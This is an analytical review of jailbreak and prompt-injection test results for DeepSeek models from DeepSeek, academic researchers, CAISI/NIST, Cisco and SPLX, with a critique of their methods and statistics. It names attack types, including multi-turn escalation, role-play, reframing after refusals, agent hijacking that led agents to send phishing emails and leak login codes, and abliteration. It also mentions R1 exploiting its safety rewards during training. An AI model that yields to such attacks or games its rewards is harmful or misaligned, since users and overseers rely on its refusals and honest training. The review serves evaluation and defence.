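Wu and colleagues conclude that larger DeepSeek models are easier to jailbreak, but their results support this only in part. The success rate of one attack that uses a model's internal calculations rose from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion, but dropped to 36% at 14 billion. The direct rate hardly changed from 7 billion upwards. They also tested only one model of each size, and the 8-billion-parameter model is a Llama while the others are Qwen models. These results are weak evidence about a model with 671 billion parameters and different training.

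### DeepSeek's own jailbreak test

When DeepSeek released R1, Sauter noted that its model card did not mention red-teaming. DeepSeek later described its own red-teaming in the safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*. This test was not independent, since DeepSeek's researchers wrote the questions, assembled the 2,232 jailbreak templates and chose the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, safe or rejected. Unsafe answers fall short of the researchers' ethical and safety standards. Safe answers address the question and warn about the risks. Rejections are bare refusals from the model or the risk control system. The unsafe share is equivalent to an ASR. The table gives the unsafe and rejected shares, and the rest of the answers are safe.

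| Model | Unsafe, direct request | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, direct request | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

R1 was somewhat less safe than V3 on direct requests. Jailbreak templates doubled V3's share of unsafe responses, adding 18.8 percentage points, and more than tripled R1's, adding 60.7 points to reach 85.9%. No other model in the test came close to that rate. GPT-4o reached 30.4%, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B 29.7%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.2% and o1 12.1%. The figures for the closed models include the effect of any filters their developers use.

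With the templates, V3's rejections barely changed and R1's fell by two-thirds. The researchers write that unsafe answers and rejections both rose for all tested models, but their table contradicts this. R1's safe answers, which included a warning or a harmless alternative, fell from 69.2% to 12.2%.

With risk control, both models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to direct requests, because the system rejected many more of the jailbreaks. The researchers don't explain the extra rejections, but the system's design suggests a reason. A long jailbreak text contains more words that could match the system's keyword list, and the instructions for the review that follows include a specific warning about role-play and other jailbreaks. If R1 wrote much the same answers with and without risk control, the system stopped about two-thirds of its unsafe answers to direct requests and 95% of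 those to jailbreaks. It also seems to have stopped some safe answers, since the share of direct requests that R1 answered safely fell from 69.2% to 64.2%.

Part of the rise from 25.2% to 85.9% may come from stricter judging by GPT-4o. For the jailbreak test, the researchers changed its instructions so that it would look harder for signs of manipulation. The direct-request figures are the same as in an earlier test in the appendix, which used the original instructions. Stricter judging would not easily explain the gap between R1 and V3, because the same judge scored both.

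The 85.9% figure is fairly believable because DeepSeek has an incentive to report a lower one. The 4.3% figure needs an independent check more, because it makes DeepSeek's own service look good and supports the company's advice that others build similar filters. It also comes from fixed templates, and an attacker who adapted to the filters, for example by avoiding likely keywords, might do much better.

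### R1 and V3 under the same conditions

In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the full R1 and V3 on 3,100 requests in Chinese and English. The requests follow a Chinese standard for generative AI services, so they cover violations of "core socialist values" as well as discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. They report in their introduction that R1's average attack success rate was 30.4% higher than V3's, and that the rates for Chinese and English differed by 21.7% on average.

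Both figures are differences in percentage points and come from direct requests without any jailbreak. The results section gives the gap between the models as 31.25 points, which matches its table. V3's average rate was 9.3% in Chinese and 12.9% in English, a difference of under 4 points. R1's was 22.5% in Chinese and 62.2% in English, a difference of almost 40 points, so most of R1's disadvantage appeared only in English.

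The same team then rewrote a sample of the requests as 1,000 jailbreak attacks and had people check all the answers. This time V3 did worse, with attack success rates reaching 95% to 100% in many categories, while R1's were typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. Ying and colleagues nevertheless conclude that R1's visible chain of thought makes it riskier, but they did not test R1 with the chain hidden.

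*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of how R1 reasons, includes a smaller test with 200 HarmBench requests. A model from Meta's Llama Guard family judged the answers. R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of the direct requests (60) and V3 to 18% (36). Half of that difference comes from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. The percentages imply that this category had 28 requests, and that R1 answered 13 of them harmfully and V3 one. The two models were much closer in the other five categories.

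The researchers then had R1 write jailbreaks for the same requests. R1's rate rose 42.5 points to 72.5%, and V3's rose 48 points to 66%. The difference between them was 13 requests, small enough to be chance. The attack also worked on two small models that had answered fewer direct requests. Google's Gemma 2 9B went from 0.5% to 73%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 13.5% to 76%. The four models' rates were within 10 points of each other under the attack, compared with 29.5 points on direct requests.

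A third comparison, *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), tested the later versions R1-0528 and V3-0324 (the March 2025 update of V3) with 120 direct requests and 96 jailbreaks. The two models were nearly equal on direct requests, but the jailbreaks succeeded on 66.7% of attempts against V3-0324 and 39.6% against R1-0528.

| Test | V3, direct | R1, direct | V3, under attack | R1, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
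| *DeepSeek-R1*, models alone | 17.6% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | 9.3% | 22.5% | often 95–100% | mostly 80–90% |
| Ying and colleagues, English | 12.9% | 62.2% | often 95–100% | mostly 85–95% |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 18.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, V3-0324 and R1-0528 | 30.8% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 39.6% |

On direct requests, the original R1 was less safe than the original V3 in every row. R1 also did worse in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), correctly identifying risky content in 71% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 84% for V3, though this test measured whether the models recognised risks, not whether they refused requests. But when DeepSeek's researchers translated their own questions into 50 languages, the two models alone got almost the same safety score, 74.2% for R1 and 75.3%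 for V3.

The three tests don't consistently show either R1 or V3 to be safer under jailbreak attack. R1 was much less safe than V3 in DeepSeek's test, slightly safer in Ying and colleagues' test, and about the same in the Thoughtology test. Attack success rates for the original R1 were fairly similar across the tests, between about 70% and 95%, but V3's ranged from 36% to nearly 100%. The choice of attack is a plausible reason. DeepSeek attached ready-made templates to questions at random, and V3 may have resisted many of those. Ying and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request and safety experts refine the result. If so, R1 was vulnerable to crude attacks that V3 could resist, but both were vulnerable to better ones. That would still be a real weakness in R1, but a narrower one than the 85.9% in DeepSeek's test suggests.

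### Whether reasoning training was the cause

Thoughtology says its results raise questions about the effect of reasoning training on safety. It also says R1's failures were unsurprising because the model had not had extensive safety training. Comparing R1 with V3 can't easily show which explanation is right. DeepSeek trained the two models separately from the same base model, so R1 did not simply inherit V3's refusals.

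DeepSeek's description of the training somewhat supports the second explanation. The final stage of R1's reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the researchers used the rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400. They kept this part short because longer training with these rewards led the model to exploit them instead of improving. A model with the same reasoning ability and more safety training might have refused much more often.

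The chain of thought also gives a judge more text in which to find something harmful. On HarmBench, DeepSeek's researchers gave V3 alone a safety score of 67%. R1 alone scored 58% on its final answers and 35% when they included the chain. Counting the chain accounts for 23 of the 32 points between V3's score and R1's lower one. Someone trying to misuse R1 can read the chain, so it is right to count it, but this is a different problem from weaker refusals. DeepSeek also found that R1 did badly on copyright requests, such as requests for song lyrics. The Thoughtology test left these out, and R1 still did worse on direct requests, so copyright can't be the whole explanation.

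The difference between languages hints that reasoning is a cause of the gap between R1 and V3. Ying and colleagues found a much smaller gap in Chinese, and Thoughtology reports that R1 often wrote no chain of thought when prompted in Chinese in a separate experiment on cultural values. If R1 also skipped the chain of thought on harmful requests in Chinese, that could explain the smaller gap. Better Chinese safety data would explain it equally well, however, and none of these studies checked.

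V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it can answer with or without thinking first. In the FlagEval test, jailbreaks succeeded on 34.4% of attempts without thinking and 25.0% with it. With 96 prompts, that difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that thinking first makes a model easier to jailbreak. Results for other developers' models were mixed. Thinking cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 33% but raised that of direct requests from 18% to 33%. For the first version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, thinking raised both rates.

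Switching thinking off in V3.1 tests only the effect of reasoning while answering. Both modes use the same trained model, so comparing them can't show how training affected its refusals. DeepSeek has several intermediate versions of R1 from different stages of training and has published their coding scores, but its jailbreak table includes only the finished model. Running the same 2,232 templates on each version would show whether R1's refusals weakened during the reasoning stages or had never been strong.

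## The US government's tests of R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Pro

On 30 September 2025, the US government published tests of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates commercial AI systems for the federal government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's standards agency. One team ran the same tests on all three releases, so the results should be better evidence of change between releases than figures from different companies. However, the DeepSeek models failed the jailbreak tests so often that those tests could show little change between releases.

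CAISI tested V4 Pro in 2026 with a new benchmark, and those results need separate treatment.

### The 2025 jailbreak test

CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. For the jailbreak test, CAISI combined a well-known public jailbreak with obviously malicious requests in areas including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. According to NIST's press release for the report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

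The release doesn't give the number of requests, name the jailbreak, or explain how CAISI chose it or graded the answers. "Responded to" could mean anything from not refusing to giving full instructions. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) describes detailed answers about phishing and malware, which suggests that in many of the successes the model did more than not refuse.

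The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be due to chance, even if the test was small. With only 50 requests, as in Cisco's test, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 83% to 99% and 2% to 19%.

Differences in how CAISI ran the models are a more serious concern. Ticong writes that CAISI ran them from local weights, not through the developers' APIs. This can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three. The 94% therefore describes R1-0528 without DeepSeek's risk control system, while the closed US models probably ran with their developers' filters. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this difference as the reason open models do worse under jailbreaks.

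Missing filters can't be the main explanation, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, and CAISI found that it did not help with most of the jailbroken requests, while the DeepSeek models did. If the 8% is a simple average of the four US models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of requests, even if the other three refused everything. That is at least 62 percentage points below R1-0528. Most of R1-0528's weakness must then come from how DeepSeek trained it.

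The 8% should also be treated with caution, because a public jailbreak is a static attack that American developers may have trained their models to refuse. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a later post on its research blog, makes a similar point about security tests in general, noting that real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to the target. An attacker who did this would probably succeed on more than 8% of requests to the US models, whereas R1-0528's rate had almost no room to rise.

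### R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 compared

NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model". If this refers to the jailbreak test, R1 and V3.1 must each have responded to at least 94% of the requests, so the three models' rates were within six percentage points of one another.

Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the US models. The US range is consistent with NIST's 8%, which could be an average across models. The DeepSeek range doesn't quite fit, because DeepSeek's most secure model scored 94% in NIST's tests. Ticong's range may cover only R1 and V3.1, or only some kinds of request, though neither source confirms this. It may also be slightly wrong, as Ticong writes that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by more than 1,000%, where NIST has "nearly 1,000%". The two accounts differ by only one percentage point at the lower end, and both put DeepSeek's models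 near the maximum.

In the government's tests, R1-0528 (May 2025) appeared slightly harder to jailbreak than R1 (January 2025), and V3.1 (August 2025) slightly easier than R1-0528. Differences this small are weak evidence of a trend, and other tests found the opposite for each pair. Promptfoo's average failure rate was 13 points higher for R1-0528 than for R1, and in the FlagEval test, jailbreaks worked a little less often on V3.1 than on R1-0528.

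The test has a ceiling effect. If one model is vulnerable to crude jailbreaks and another only to good ones, a good jailbreak will work on both, and both will score close to 100%. A weaker attack might have shown the difference, as might a count of the tries each request took. Direct-request rates would also help, but NIST's release doesn't include any.

FlagEval's jailbreaks succeeded far less often than CAISI's against R1-0528, so CAISI's attack was evidently much stronger or its grading more lenient. CAISI's test still shows that nothing DeepSeek changed between January and August 2025 gave its models much protection against one well-known jailbreak.

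### Agent hijacking

CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of doing its user's task. For earlier experiments, CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates a workplace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. The agent gets an ordinary task in one of these settings, and the tester checks whether it carries out planted instructions that it encounters along the way.

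In the 2025 evaluation, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the US frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. NIST's release doesn't give the two rates behind the ratio, which makes it hard to interpret. The rates could be 12% and 1%, for example, or 96% and 8%.

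Press reports give a few of the rates, though not for R1-0528. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model did so in none.

The twelvefold figure also applies only to the frontier models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI found only that gpt-oss was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model, so the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models on hijacking may have been small.

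Hijacking tests measure whether an agent can tell its user's instructions apart from instructions in text it finds. The user is the victim of someone else's instruction, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the model should withhold. The hijacker's instruction can also look harmless, such as a request to forward an email, and an agent that refused to forward any email would be useless. A developer could improve resistance to hijacking without changing how the model responds to a request for malware, or the other way round, so the twelvefold result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's refusals.

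CAISI's blog post describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, and some far more often than others.

### Political framing and criticism

In NIST's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a national victory. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was acting under President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which it must study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. It also lists ensuring US dominance of international standards among its functions. CAISI was therefore not a neutral party, although its own warnings were milder than Lutnick's statement. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, noted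 that CAISI called the results preliminary and did not endorse any system or developer.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, who hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The jailbreak figure is a poor argument for that ban, because a civil servant who uses DeepSeek to summarise a document isn't trying to jailbreak it. The hijacking result is more relevant, at least where staff would use the model as an agent with access to email or files.

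Eric Hartford, a developer of "uncensored" models, was the report's harshest critic. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called it a "political hit piece disguised as science". Much of the essay argues that the report contains no evidence of spyware or backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, and that running the weights locally sends no data to China. These points may usefully answer the online panic that Hartford describes, but they have no bearing on the jailbreak test. Hartford accepts CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than "heavily safety-tuned" US models, and attributes it to lower spending on safety training.

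Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which would have shown that open models in general have fewer safeguards. This is factually wrong, since CAISI tested gpt-oss, which is an open model. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but doesn't mention that CAISI included it. The complaint still has some merit, because Meta's Llama did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's January test. If CAISI had included Llama, the headline contrast between Chinese and American models might have looked more like one between developers who had put a lot of work into refusals and developers who hadn't. The gpt-oss result shows that an open model could do much better by August 2025, but not that most American open models did.

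Hartford also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which nobody else can reproduce. Private questions have the advantage that developers can't train their models on them. When CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro's capabilities, the model did worse on CAISI's tests, some of them private, than on those DeepSeek had chosen to report. But when a jailbreak test is private, outsiders can't check whether the requests were really malicious or whether the grader was too strict. They can still download the same models and try public jailbreaks on their own requests. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1 without risk control also gave a very high rate, which supports CAISI's broad result.

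Political pressure could have affected which models CAISI compared and which results NIST put first, but there is less reason to think that it changed the counts. CAISI also published findings favorable to DeepSeek. Its May 2026 evaluation found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 release had stressed that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best.

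CAISI has since come under more pressure. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why one CAISI leader was removed after four days and another left after three months. The letter also cites press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some model assessments and had stopped releasing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. Khanna is an opposition politician asking questions, and the letter doesn't establish that these reports are true. If they are, the interference doesn't look like a simple campaign against Chinese models, since the censorship results were among the most damaging. The greater problem is that readers can't know what CAISI measured but didn't publish.

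### The 2026 benchmark and V4 Pro

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not jailbreaks. CAISI published safeguard results for V4 Pro on 8 July, as a comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which is mainly about an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing developer. The assessment came out before V4 Pro's general release in August, so the DeepSeek model it tested was the April preview.

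For this assessment CAISI used a private set of 30 single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, covering attack planning, exploit development, sabotage and getting past common defences. Many cybersecurity questions have legitimate uses, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It first tested each model on the requests without a jailbreak, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the result for the one that worked best on that model. This tends to give a higher rate than using a single jailbreak fixed in advance.

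CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail. The compliance score is the share of answers that a grading model judged to comply fully with the request. For the detail score, CAISI listed relevant keywords for each request and measured what percentage of them appeared in the answer. The detail score is useful because a jailbreak can get a model to comply but still produce a vague or confused answer, which the compliance score would miss. GLM-5.2's answers, for example, tended to contain less relevant detail under the best jailbreak than without one. Keywords are a rough measure, however, since an answer can contain all the right terms and still be wrong.

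A separate set of sensitive biology questions has the same two scores. CAISI states that it did not check the accuracy of those answers.

The 2026 assessment also explains more clearly how CAISI ran the models. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, because someone who hosts the models privately would get them in that form. It tested the American models through their developers' services, with the filters used in the public versions switched on. CAISI warns that tests through DeepSeek's API might give different results. For V4 Pro the difference may be small, since FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, reports success rates of 98% to 100% through that API in its *Security Stress Test*.

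CAISI charts V4 Pro's safeguard scores without printing the numbers, but its written findings give a rough ranking. GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak, and appeared "potentially more robust" to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models, V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2, which answered far more than the American models.

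The cyber ranking is less certain, and CAISI qualifies it with "potentially". With 30 requests, each one changes the measured rate by 3.3 percentage points, and even a model that complied with all 30 could have a true compliance rate as low as 88%. At 15 out of 30, the confidence interval would run from about 31% to 69%, so only a large difference between two models would be convincing.

Requests with an obvious bad purpose can also make a model look safer than it is. GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten agentic tasks that involved developing exploits for known software flaws without the malicious framing. V4 Pro might behave similarly, and its score on the 30 requests would then be a poor guide to how much it would help an attacker who didn't state a malicious purpose.

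These scores are a lower limit on the risk of misuse for open-weight models, because someone with the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, a procedure called abliteration, and then needs no jailbreak. CAISI did not test altered models.

### Why the 2025 and 2026 results are not one series

V4 Pro's 2026 result is hard to compare with R1-0528's 94%. The same agency ran both tests on downloaded weights, but the tests had little else in common.

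| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | V4 Pro (April preview) |
| Requests | Overtly malicious, in areas including biology, hacking and cybercrime | 30 malicious cyber requests, and a separate biology set |
| Jailbreak | A common public technique | The most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Measure | Share of requests the model responded to | Share of answers that fully complied, and share of relevant keywords |
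| US models in the safeguard tests | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 were in the evaluation | GPT-5.5 and recent versions of Opus |

Among the changes, choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model should raise the attack success rate, while counting only full compliance should lower it if the 2025 graders accepted partial answers. The new requests could raise or lower it. If V4 Pro scored 80% on the new test, it could be more resistant than R1-0528, equally resistant but graded more strictly, or less resistant but tested on requests that DeepSeek's models tend to refuse.

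CAISI could settle this by running R1-0528 on the 2026 benchmark. The weights are public, and testing 30 requests with 30 jailbreaks would take at most 900 answers, plus 30 for the direct requests. A result close to V4 Pro's would suggest that DeepSeek had made little progress against jailbreaks in the eleven months between the two releases. If both models scored near 100%, the new benchmark would have the same ceiling problem as the old one, and the direct-request and detail scores would be more useful to compare.

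## Tests of V3.1 by Cisco and SPLX

The security start-up SPLX published tests of V3.1 in September 2025, and Cisco published its own in November. Cisco found that 18% of its single-turn attacks on V3.1 succeeded. It had reported 100% for R1 in January, but it changed nearly every part of its test in between, so the difference doesn't show that DeepSeek's models became safer. In SPLX's tests, V3.1's safety score ranged from 12 to 99 out of 100 depending on the deployer's system prompt.

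### Cisco's study of eight open-weight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight models from eight developers. In the single-turn test, they gave each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private database. In the multi-turn test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as the attacker and revised its messages based on the target's answers. It used five types of attack to pursue 96 malicious aims, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation.

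| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.58 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.85 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.94 |
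| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.53 |

Among the eight models, V3.1 had the second-highest single-turn rate and the fourth-highest multi-turn rate. Its single-turn rate corresponds to 185 successful prompts, 14 more than Llama's, so chance could easily explain which of the two ranked higher. V3.1's multi-turn rate was 4.4 times its single-turn rate. Cisco describes the increase across all eight models as two- to tenfold, but its figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

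All five types of multi-turn attack worked on V3.1 most of the time:

- contextual ambiguity: 86.91%
- reframing after a refusal: 82.37%
- gradual escalation: 80.19%
- splitting a request into parts: 79.66%
- role-play: 71.48%

Role-play was also the least effective type of attack against Gemma, GLM and gpt-oss, perhaps because developers have trained their models against it more than against other types.

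The number of conversations per model is unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", which would be about 62 per model, with an average of five to ten turns each. But 96 aims and five types of attack make 480 combinations, so 499 may be the number for each model. No whole number of successes out of either 62 or 499 gives exactly 79.65%. In Cisco's later study of closed models, Conley and Chang counted about 466 attacks per model in about 97 conversations, and the 2025 study may have had a similar structure.

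V3.1's multi-turn rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points if it were based on 62 conversations, and under four if it were based on nearly 500. V3.1 did clearly worse than Phi-4 in either case, but its small advantage over Llama and Qwen3 is convincing only with the larger sample.

GPT-3.5 Turbo both ran the multi-turn attacks and judged whether they had worked. Cisco argues that this made the assessment objective. It made the scoring uniform, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is much older than the models tested and could have misjudged their answers. It may also have been a weak attacker, in which case a newer model would have succeeded more often.

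Cisco warns that the results may include false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the test may be difficult or give different results. False positives would distort the single-turn rates most, because most of those answers were safe. If the judge had wrongly marked one in twenty safe answers as unsafe, V3.1's true single-turn rate would be about 14% instead of 18%, but its multi-turn rate would be only about one point lower. Other researchers can't check this by rerunning the prompts, because the database is private.

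As a partial check, Cisco compares its results for gpt-oss-20b with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused 96% to 98% of requests. Those rates are reasonably close to Cisco's single-turn result, but they can't be used to check its multi-turn result.

Chang and colleagues also don't specify whether V3.1 ran in thinking or non-thinking mode, which can matter a lot for some models. In Conley and Chang's study, turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn attack success rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43%.

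### Why 100% for R1 and 18% for V3.1 do not show an improvement

The two Cisco tests differ in every item that affects an attack success rate.

| | January 2025, R1 | November 2025, V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 from HarmBench | 1,024 single-turn prompts from a private database; 96 aims for the multi-turn test |
| Attack | An algorithm searched for a wording that worked on the target | Ready-made prompts; conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo adapted |
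| Attempts | Many wordings possible for each request, limit not given | One try per single-turn prompt; conversations of five to ten turns on average |
| Judge | Automatic refusal detection, with people verifying the jailbreaks | A language model |
| Failure | The search found a jailbreak for the request | The model gave harmful or inappropriate content, revealed private information such as its system prompt, or bypassed a built-in restriction |
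| Result | 100% | 18.07% single-turn, 79.65% multi-turn |

The number of attempts probably matters most. Suppose every attempt on a model has an 18% chance of success, independent of the others. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.98

so a model that fails 18% of single attempts could fail 98% of requests when the attacker gets 20 tries at each. Real attempts are not independent, and a model may refuse some requests however often the attacker rewords them. On the other hand, a search algorithm learns from its failures, so its later attempts should be better than its first. A rate of 18% in the November test is therefore compatible with a rate near 100% in the January one.

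Cisco's R1 and November tests also measured different things, because the requests and the definition of failure differed. R1 was given HarmBench requests for something harmful and failed if it answered affirmatively. The November prompts covered 102 kinds of threat, including leaks of private information, and a model could fail by producing something merely "inappropriate". The 18% is also an average over techniques that varied widely in strength. V3.1's rate was 26% in the category that Cisco calls semantic manipulation, so a larger share of those prompts would have raised the average.

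Meta's models help show how much the change of test matters. In January, Cisco reported a 96% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 405B. In November, Llama 3.3 70B had a single-turn rate of 16.7%. This drop of 79 percentage points is almost as large as DeepSeek's 82, but Meta had released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, before the January test. Although the two Llama models differ in size and may differ in safety training, the new test is a much more likely reason for most of the drop than a sudden improvement in Meta's safety training.

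V3.1's multi-turn rate of 79.65% is a closer match for the January test's 100%, because both attacks adapted to the target. But the lower rate is not evidence of progress. The January test counted a request as broken if any wording worked, while the multi-turn rate is an average over five types of attack. One of those types, contextual ambiguity, reached 87%. If Cisco tried each aim once with every type, at least 87% of the aims must have succeeded with at least one type, and the share could be close to 100%.

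Other evidence also gives little reason to believe in a large improvement. V3.1 appears to have responded to at least 94% of CAISI's jailbroken requests in the same autumn. Cisco launched a public security leaderboard in March 2026, and *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that some DeepSeek models were among the ten lowest-ranked at launch, but doesn't name them.

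Cisco could have measured the change directly by running its January search on V3.1 or its November prompts on R1.

### Whether developers' priorities explain the differences

Chang and colleagues suggest that a developer's priorities explain the gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates. They say Meta and Alibaba concentrate on capability and leave safety measures to whoever deploys the model, while Google and OpenAI put more emphasis on safety. They base this on the developers' technical reports and model cards, not on measurements of how much safety training each model received.

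The results fit the explanation fairly well at the extremes. Alibaba, Mistral and Meta had the three largest gaps, and Google and OpenAI had the two smallest. Cisco notes that Mistral describes its model as having no moderation mechanisms.

However, this classification has no fixed rule for sorting developers, so it is easy to describe each one in a way that suits its model's score. Cisco lists Meta with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft as developers that reported taking steps against malicious fine-tuning, meaning further training that removes a model's refusals. By that standard, Meta belongs with the more careful developers, but its model had one of the largest gaps.

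The evidence about DeepSeek's safety work is particularly thin. Cisco writes that DeepSeek's technical report did not acknowledge safety or security, but it cites the 2024 report on V3, which came out months before V3.1, so the omission doesn't show how much safety work went into V3.1. DeepSeek's later paper on R1 does describe safety training.

Model size is another possible explanation. Gemma has one billion parameters, while V3.1 has 671 billion. A very small model may lose track of a long conversation or lack the knowledge to achieve the attacker's aim, and the judge would record either failure as a successful defence. Gemma, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b are the three smallest models in the study, and they had three of the four lowest multi-turn rates. Gemma's single-turn rate was more than twice that of Phi-4 or gpt-oss-20b, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google's attention to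 safety made Gemma the most robust.

Cisco leaves the effect of size to future research and proposes comparing larger and smaller models from the same family. Because the study tests only one model from each developer, it can't separate the effect of developers' priorities from that of size, age or training method. Priorities may well matter, but these eight results are weak evidence that they do. Conley and Chang describe their later study as comparative, not causal. In the accompanying blog post, Cisco calls multi-turn weakness "not an artifact" of capability-first development, though it reports that wider gaps tend to come from developers that publicly emphasise capability.

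Cisco had a commercial interest in these tests too. It ran them with part of its AI Defense product and says the findings are meant to show "the value of professional AI security solutions". But this interest doesn't explain why V3.1 did worse than gpt-oss, since Cisco sells protection for both.

### SPLX's test with three system prompts

SPLX's *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes more than 3,000 attack scenarios, which the company ran on V3.1 in three configurations. The first had no system prompt. The second had a short one with security instructions like those a financial software company might write. For the third, SPLX strengthened the instructions with its Prompt Hardening tool.

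SPLX's scores run in the opposite direction to an attack success rate, so higher means safer.

| Score | What it covers | No system prompt | Basic | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Jailbreaks, access to sensitive data, manipulation of the model | 50.42 | 41.07 | 72.60 |
| Safety | Harmful and illegal content, privacy violations, deceptive information | 12.26 | 90.35 | 98.53 |
| Hallucination and trustworthiness | Accuracy of information and external references | not tested | 7.75 | 100 |
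| Business alignment | Damage to the brand, promotion of competitors, intentional misuse | 1.58 | 57.74 | 84.53 |

If the scores are the percentages of probes that the model passed, a safety score of 12.26 means that V3.1 failed nearly 88% of the safety probes. Neither the safety score nor the security score is quite a jailbreak rate, because SPLX's security category includes attempts to extract data as well as jailbreaks, and its safety category includes privacy and deception as well as harmful content.

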